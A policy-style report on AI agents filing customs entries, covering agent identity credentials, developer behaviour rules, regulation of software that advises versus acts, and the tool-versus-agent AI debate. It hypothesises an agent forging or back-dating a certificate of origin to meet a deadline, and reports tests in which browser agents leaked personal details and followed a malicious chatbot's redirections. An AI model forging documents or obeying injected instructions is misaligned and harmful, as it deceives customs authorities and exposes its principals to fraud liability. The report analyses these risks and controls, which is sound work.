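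The case study projects that businesses will be able to verify an agent in seconds instead of days, with less fraud and one credential that works in many countries. It describes the use for AI agents as between a concept and a pilot, to be developed between 2026 and 2028. The nearest working example in *Why AI Agents Need Verifiable Organizational Identity* (Kech, 2026) is a hackathon entry, which Kech calls a prototype, that lets customers verify a company's voice or chat agent. GLEIF would also gain from wider use of its own codes.

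CBP might gain only modestly from the credential, because it already restricts access to its filing interface and so can usually tell which firm's account sent an entry. The credential would add the name of the person who authorised the agent and the limits that person set. An authority dealing with an unfamiliar foreign firm would learn more, but its computer system would first need the ability to read the credential, and according to the case study, no economy in the region has rules on identifying AI agents in trade.

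Singapore's financial regulator is helping to develop a "Know Your Agent" protocol, which Tan reports will cover an agent's identity, its authority and the evidence that it is reliable. GovTech is building an internal register of the government's AI agents and the officers responsible for them. AsiaOne reports that a national register is only a possibility for now. For customs, US-PECC recommends, as a medium-term priority, that the region's governments work out how their filing platforms should verify agents and allocate liability.

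### What developers tell their models to do

A firm that buys an agent also depends on how the developer trained the model inside it. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, tells them to act within an agreed scope, keep side effects small and check with the user before steps that are hard to reverse. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models says that constant questions waste time. It asks Claude to keep working where it can and prefer reversible choices, but to take special care just before a potentially destructive action, when a pause is most likely to be worth the delay. It also says it is better for Claude to report that it can't do a task than to get round a safeguard.

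Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct in September 2026. THE Journal reported that the draft ranks human control above finishing a task, and that a model must fail a task it can complete only by working around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training.

These rules are general, so a model has to recognise when they apply. A customs filing deletes nothing and looks much like any other web form, so a model could easily treat clicking the final button as routine. The clothing firm should tell the agent that filing is binding, and keep the technical block in case the agent fails to follow the instruction.

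Evidence on whether models follow such rules is mixed. Anthropic's 2026 study of its programming agent found that, on the most complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it. This does not show that the agent asks about the right things. For example, an agent could check the spelling of the factory's name but never mention that the fibre content is missing.

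Google and three Singapore agencies had less reassuring results when they tested agents that operate a web browser. In one test, described by IMDA, the agent filled in applications for social assistance and was supposed to leave out irrelevant personal details. It included them in a significant number of cases, sometimes because it treated everything it had been given as required. In another test, a malicious chatbot directed the agent to visit other web addresses, which it sometimes did. IMDA's summary gives no failure rates, so it can't show how often an AI agent in customs would make similar mistakes. The results do support IMDA's advice not to rely on prompts alone.

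### A missing certificate

Suppose the jackets could enter duty-free under a trade agreement if the clothing firm held a certificate of origin, but the file doesn't contain one. The duty would otherwise be $7,000. The goods are at the port, and the firm has told its agent to file today at the lowest lawful rate.

The agent could simply stop. That is safe, but a clerk may not discover the problem until the filing deadline is close.

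It would be better for the agent to stop and ask. A good message would name the missing certificate, include a draft question to the factory, and explain that the firm could either wait for the certificate or pay the full 14% now. Some US trade agreements let an importer claim the lower rate up to a year after import, so the firm might still recover the $7,000 if it pays now. A person should choose, because the answer depends on how urgently the firm needs the jackets and how likely the factory is to have the certificate.

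The agent could also invent a certificate. It might generate a complete document or do something less obvious, such as changing the date on last month's certificate or ticking the box that says the firm holds one. In each case the clothing firm would be making a false claim to customs, even if none of its staff had seen it.

A customs authority might not notice a forged certificate of origin. In US-PECC's report, Turing Space, which sells software for detecting forged documents, says that anyone can now produce a credible certificate from a prompt, and that inspectors under time pressure can't reliably spot the forgery. The company benefits if the problem seems serious. Still, an agent that can write an invoice summary has most of the skills it needs to write a certificate.

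The developers' rules all suggest that the agent should ask or report failure. The firm can add a technical control by making the filing program accept certificates only from a folder that the agent can read but not change. Staff, or a system the agent does not control, would put documents there after receiving them from the factory. The program would also have to tick the box itself, and only when it found a matching file.

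This would stop the agent from attaching a certificate it had forged, but not from attaching a genuine one that had expired. Cyber Sierra had a similar problem when its agent relied on outdated documents, and solved it by recording each document's version and expiry date so that the system offered the agent only current ones. GLEIF's credential would not prevent either mistake, because an authorised agent can attach a false certificate to an entry otherwise within its mandate.

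The firm can test all this before launch. It could give the agent 50 old shipments, remove the certificate from ten of them and count how often the agent stops, asks for the certificate or invents one. IMDA recommends repeating such tests under varied conditions, because an agent can respond differently to the same input. Some runs should therefore include a deadline or an impatient message from a manager. Ten missing certificates are too few for much confidence, since an agent that invented none in the test could still invent one about a quarter of the time when a certificate is missing. The 40 complete files matter too, because an agent that asked about every shipment would never invent a certificate but would save the firm little work.

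## Should the rules depend on whether software advises or acts?

Proposals for AI in trade, such as ESCAP's, are usually stricter about agents than about tools that only make suggestions. Customs law mostly doesn't make this distinction. A clothing firm owes the same duty on its jackets whether a clerk accepted the wrong tariff code from a tool or an agent chose it.

The case for treating agents more strictly has four parts:

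- A filing has legal effect and a suggestion does not.
- Customs law expects a person to have exercised judgement about the contents of a filing.
- An agent can repeat one error across many filings before anyone notices.
- Nobody can undo some of the consequences of a wrong filing.

Each of these is partly true, but none of them separates agents neatly from other software.

### Legal effect

A tool that suggests the 4% code costs the clothing firm nothing until somebody uses the suggestion. Once CBP has the entry, the firm has made a false statement and may face a penalty. A regulator can also easily tell whether software advises or acts by checking whether it has access to the filing system.

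Advice that a clerk always accepts has the same effect as action. If a tool suggests 30 wrong codes, a clerk who accepts everything lets all 30 through, just as an agent filing alone would. The EU's top court reasoned similarly about credit scores in the SCHUFA case, because lenders relied on them so heavily.

A defender of the distinction between advising and acting could reply that a firm can retrain a careless clerk or give her more time, while a firm without a clerk has nobody to retrain. That is a good reason to favour firms whose clerks really check the software's advice, but it doesn't justify favouring every firm that has a clerk.

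Rule-based software acts, but few people think it needs special rules. *Agentic AI and the Intelligence Revolution at Borders* (Ciss, 2026) divides three decades of customs technology into systems that execute fixed instructions, AI tools that flag cases for officers, and agents that pursue objectives across several systems. If sending data to customs were dangerous in itself, regulators would have restricted simple filing scripts long ago. An agent differs from those scripts because it also chooses the tariff code.

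A better test is whether software chose the contents of a filing and sent it without a person checking. Unlike a rule written only for agents, this test would also cover a fixed workflow in which a language model picks the tariff code and the next step files it.

### Judgement

Ciss, who runs the customs software company Webb Fontaine, argues that an officer's authority "cannot be delegated to a model, however capable." US-PECC similarly describes human control as the way to preserve legal authority, professional judgement and accountability, and warns against treating it as a symbolic safeguard.

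This argument is stronger for customs officers than for importers. An officer who detains the jackets uses the state's power over someone else's property, and the owner can reasonably expect a person to be accountable for that decision. Legislators can still choose differently, as Australia did when it let computers make customs decisions in an officer's name.

An importer describes its own goods and pays if the description is wrong. If it tests an agent and checks samples of the agent's filings, it is judging the agent instead of each entry. That is worse than a specialist reading every entry, but it may be better than a clerk glancing at each one for 29 seconds.

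Human involvement can also make corruption easier. Ciss, like the customs and IMF guidance that ESCAP cites, links less human contact at borders with less corruption. An officer who decides which containers to release can take bribes to release them. If an authority receives 10,000 declarations a day and software releases 9,700 of them, officers can take bribes on only the other 300. However, a corrupt employee who can change the software's settings could release far more goods than any one officer could.

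Neither ESCAP nor Ciss gives figures for the effect, and Ciss's company sells software to customs administrations.

### Repeated errors

The cost of a repeated error depends on how often it happens and how long it lasts:

missing duty = entries per day × days until someone notices × missing duty per entry

For the jackets, this is 1 entry a day × 200 working days × $5,000 per entry, or $1 million. At that rate, a clerk reusing a saved code could have caused the same loss. An agent that filed 200 entries in an afternoon would make late discovery much more expensive, but the loss in this example comes from 200 working days without a proper check.

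A shared classification tool can spread an error further than one firm's agent. Suppose 100 brokers use a tool that wrongly suggests the 4% code, and each broker enters ten shipments of similar jackets a week. The tool makes 1,000 wrong suggestions a week, and if clerks catch 60% of them, the brokers still file 400 wrong entries. The clothing firm's agent would file only five wrong entries a week.

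One advantage of the shared tool is that many people see its suggestions. If ten clerks each had an independent 60% chance of noticing the error, the chance that all ten missed it would be about one in 10,000. After a single report, the vendor could fix the code for everyone. In practice, all ten are more likely to miss the error because they see the same misleading explanation. A busy clerk who notices it may also correct her own entry without reporting it.

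Agents can also help find errors sooner. According to PYMNTS's *Expeditors’ AI Agents Save 128,000 Hours a Year* (2026), the Atlanta branch of the logistics company Expeditors built an agent that audits every customs filing for one customer. In hours, it does work that would have needed nine or ten full-time employees. The freight forwarder Flexport has launched an agent that lets importers audit their brokers, according to AAP's *Flexport Launches Technology to Automate Tariff Refunds*. If the rules made every agent harder to use, firms might give up these checks too.

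### Consequences nobody can undo

The clothing firm can correct its duty, but it may not be able to get back jackets it has sold in breach of a safety rule. This is a good reason to require approval before software files an entry for goods that need a permit or a safety check, and to be careful when a person files too, since the jackets are just as hard to recover.

Advice can also have lasting consequences, even when the software files nothing. If a tool wrongly reports that the firm's goods need no import permit, the firm may ship them and find out only when they reach the port that it can't bring them in.

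Most of what agents do is easy to reverse. Anthropic used its Claude model to classify nearly a million actions by its customers' agents, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Almost half of the actions were in software engineering, so the figure may not hold for trade. Still, a rule that covers every agent action would restrict looking up a tariff note as much as filing an entry.

### Three other places to draw the line

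Regulators could avoid distinguishing between software that advises and software that acts by judging results. Chang Kai Hsin, the legal scholar who wrote US-PECC's chapter on regulation, argues that governments should regulate outcomes rather than technical methods, because a rule that prescribes a particular model or document workflow may be obsolete before it takes effect. The chapter's requirements are accuracy, robustness, human oversight, cybersecurity, traceability, auditability and the possibility of appeal. Under such rules, an importer would have to meet the same accuracy standard whether it used a clerk, a script or an agent.

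But accuracy is slow and expensive to measure. To be 95% confident that a filer gets fewer than one code in 200 wrong, an auditor must check about 600 random entries and find no errors. UPS files enough for that, but the clothing firm makes only 200 entries in 40 weeks. The list also includes human oversight, which is a method rather than an outcome, and this reopens the question of how much a person must do when software acts.

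Another option is to regulate each action by its stakes and how easily it can be reversed. ESCAP's conditions for pilots and Singapore's framework for agents already work partly this way. An agent could read and draft freely, but a costly or irreversible filing would need approval even if a simple script prepared it. If customs work resembled Anthropic's sample, people would approve only about eight of every 1,000 actions.

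The stakes of choosing a tariff code are often hidden, though. The jackets' entry shows a modest $2,000 in duty, and only someone who knows the right code can see that $5,000 is missing. A regulator would have to rely on rough signs of risk, such as a high value, a new product or a permit requirement. The regulator also can't assume that firms will supervise difficult work more closely. Anthropic found some human involvement in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on complex ones.

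The United States relies heavily on licences. CBP can object to an unlicensed platform that suggests ten-digit codes, but an unlicensed company may transmit a finished entry. The rule on foreign importers that starts in January 2027 adds to licensed brokers' duties. According to Newsroom America, brokers must keep for five years the records that show whether a client is a US importer. They must also stop filing for clients that don't qualify, unless the broker itself has passed CTPAT validation.

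With licensing, CBP doesn't need to define AI, and it always has a known person or company in the United States to hold responsible. But a licence shows that a person passed an examination, not that the broker's software is accurate. Licensing also leaves a large gap, because importers don't need a licence to file for their own goods.

The table shows how each approach would treat three uses of AI for the jackets.

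| Basis for the rules | A clerk accepts every suggested code | An agent drafts entries but can't file | The clothing firm's own agent files alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice or action | Lighter rules | Lighter rules, unless they cover all agents | Stricter rules |
| Outcomes | Depends on errors in the filed entries | Depends on errors in the filed entries | Depends on errors in the filed entries |
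| Stakes and reversibility | A real check for high-stakes entries | Free to draft | Approval for high-stakes entries |
| Licence | The vendor may need one | The vendor may need one | None needed |

A regulator could combine these approaches by requiring approval for high-stakes filings at first, then relaxing it for firms that prove their error rates are low. Licensing would still determine who may work for others. The distinction between advising and acting would remain a useful starting point, because a regulator can check within minutes whether software can file, while reliable error rates may take months to collect.

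### The argument over tool AI

Any rule that is lenient towards assistive tools is based on the assumption that they will stay assistive. People who study risks from very powerful AI have argued about this since before today's language models existed. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Holden Karnofsky (2012), then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised a charity working on those risks for neglecting the difference between a "tool" and an "agent".

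Karnofsky wrote that both kinds of software start by calculating, from some data, which action would best achieve a specified result. A tool then displays and explains the answer, while an agent carries out the action. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the best one, leaving the driver free to ignore it. He wrote that in almost all software, programmers can separate the calculation from the action and leave the action out. For the jackets, this would mean building software that finds the best tariff code but cannot file it.

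He argued that even a very intelligent tool would be much safer than an agent, because it would have no goal of its own and so no reason to trick its user. He accepted that a tool could misunderstand a question and rank the wrong option first. A tool makes that mistake when it suggests the 4% code, so the safety he described would do little to prevent ordinary customs errors.

Karnofsky also considered the objection that people would build agents anyway to get ahead of their rivals. He replied that they would be ignoring conventional wisdom about safety, and that security measures were needed to stop them from launching unsafe agents.

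Gwern Branwen replied in 2016 with *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Despite the title, the essay is mainly about why people will choose agents. Part of the case is economic. As software gets faster, the person checking it takes up a growing share of the time and limits any further gain. If the person accounts for a share *h* of the original time, then:

greatest possible speed-up = 1 / *h*

Suppose a broker spends ten minutes on a declaration, including five minutes of review. Even if software did everything else instantly, the broker could work only twice as fast. If review took two of the ten minutes, the broker could work at most five times as fast. To go any faster, the broker would have to shorten the review or skip it.

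Branwen adds that people check a tool less as they come to trust it, and gives the example of chess played by teams of people and computers. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, players mostly chose between moves that computers suggested. From about 2007, more and more games were decided by human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square. Customs could reach that stage too, but probably hasn't yet, because specialists are still better than software at assigning full tariff codes.

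Branwen also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools because they can choose what to look up, which data to collect and how long to work on a problem. An agent can behave like a tool by only answering questions, so in principle it should never do worse.

Tests on tariff codes partly support this, since GPT-5 did much better in an agent that could look things up than on its own. But a fixed workflow roughly matched that agent on six-digit codes, so it isn't clear that the freedom to plan helps much. An agent also doesn't need permission to file in order to look up a tariff note. Karnofsky had already allowed for tools that collect data through a limited set of safe actions, so he and Branwen disagree less about research than about letting software act on its conclusions.

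Karnofsky later became less confident in the distinction. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he wrote that he had seen no AI researchers make a similar argument. He also thought that reinforcement learning, which trains software through rewards, might make effective agents easier to build than effective tools. Deep learning had made him doubt that people would be able to see how a tool reached its answer. He still thought the tool approach had potential, but saw a greater risk than before that it would be infeasible.

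### Do trade tools become agents?

Some companies are moving in the direction Branwen predicted. Flexport describes its platform as evolving "from a visibility layer to an automation and execution engine", and its new features include an automated process for tariff refunds. UPS has automated most of its customs clearances, although it did not say how much of that work agents did. Expeditors says its top 150 agents save 128,000 hours a year, roughly the work of 64 full-time employees, but it has not said how it counts those hours. PYMNTS reports that more than six in ten chief financial officers would let autonomous AI monitor new regulations and adapt to them.

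The pressure should be strongest for cheap goods. Suppose a five-minute review costs $3, 3% of codes are wrong and the reviewer catches 60% of the errors. If each wrong code leaves $5,000 in duty unpaid, a review corrects $90 on average, far more than it costs. For a $50 parcel where an error leaves $5 unpaid, the same review corrects only nine cents on average. When CBP suspended the exemption for goods worth $800 or less, it therefore created many entries for which human review may cost more than the duty it corrects.

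This weakens Karnofsky's reply about rivals. A carrier that automates nine-cent reviews is not recklessly seeking power, and a security measure aimed at dangerous agents would seem disproportionate. Errors can still matter to a customs authority, because a $5 error repeated on 100,000 parcels costs $500,000.

Other products still only advise, whatever they are called. Air Freight News' *Magaya launches ACEbridge AI compliance agent* describes software that answers questions about US filing rules and cites official CBP sources. Magaya calls the software an agent, but the article describes it only as giving guidance. Regulators therefore can't use product names to determine which software acts.

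Branwen accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters can slow or even stop firms from adopting agents, but thinks the pressure to adopt them will remain. This seems right in customs. It is technically simple for a firm to keep a tool from becoming an agent by denying it access to the filing system. But the firm must then keep paying people to file, and will have less reason to do so as the software improves.

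### Will agents replace the single-window portal?

Many governments run a "single window", an electronic entry point where a trader submits data once for all the agencies that need it. In *Will AI Kill the Single Window?*, an article published by ESCAP, Duval, Haider and Pamulapat write that agents could make its website unnecessary. The agents could prepare a declaration, look for missing certificates, check the tariff and send data directly to each agency's computers. The trader would deal only with a logistics platform or an AI assistant.

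Duval and colleagues expect the single window to survive as infrastructure that agents connect to. Governments would still have to provide common data standards, clear rules and institutions that traders trust. Haider runs Pakistan's single window and has an interest in its survival, but the argument is sound. Even if an agent bypassed the portal, customs would need to know who sent the declaration for the jackets and which rules applied to it.

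The portal also lets a person review the declaration on screen before sending it, a function that Duval and colleagues do not discuss. Without the portal, an importer would need another place for that check. The importer's own software could hold the entry until a manager approves it, or the government's system could reject certain entries that lack proof of approval. Otherwise, a firm could turn an AI assistant that advises into one that acts simply by connecting it to the customs system.

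People also make up for bad data in ways that an agent may not. A clerk who reads "jacket, mixed fabric" on an invoice may remember that this factory usually means polyester, or phone to ask. Duval and colleagues want governments to publish tariffs, licence conditions and document requirements in a form computers can interpret, instead of as scanned forms. They also argue that repeatedly using AI to clean up data is wasteful when standards could have made the data clear from the start.

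Better data would help agents, but it could also make them less necessary. If the factory had to state the fibre content in a standard field, a simple script could copy it into the declaration, and the importer would need an agent only for cases the standard did not cover.
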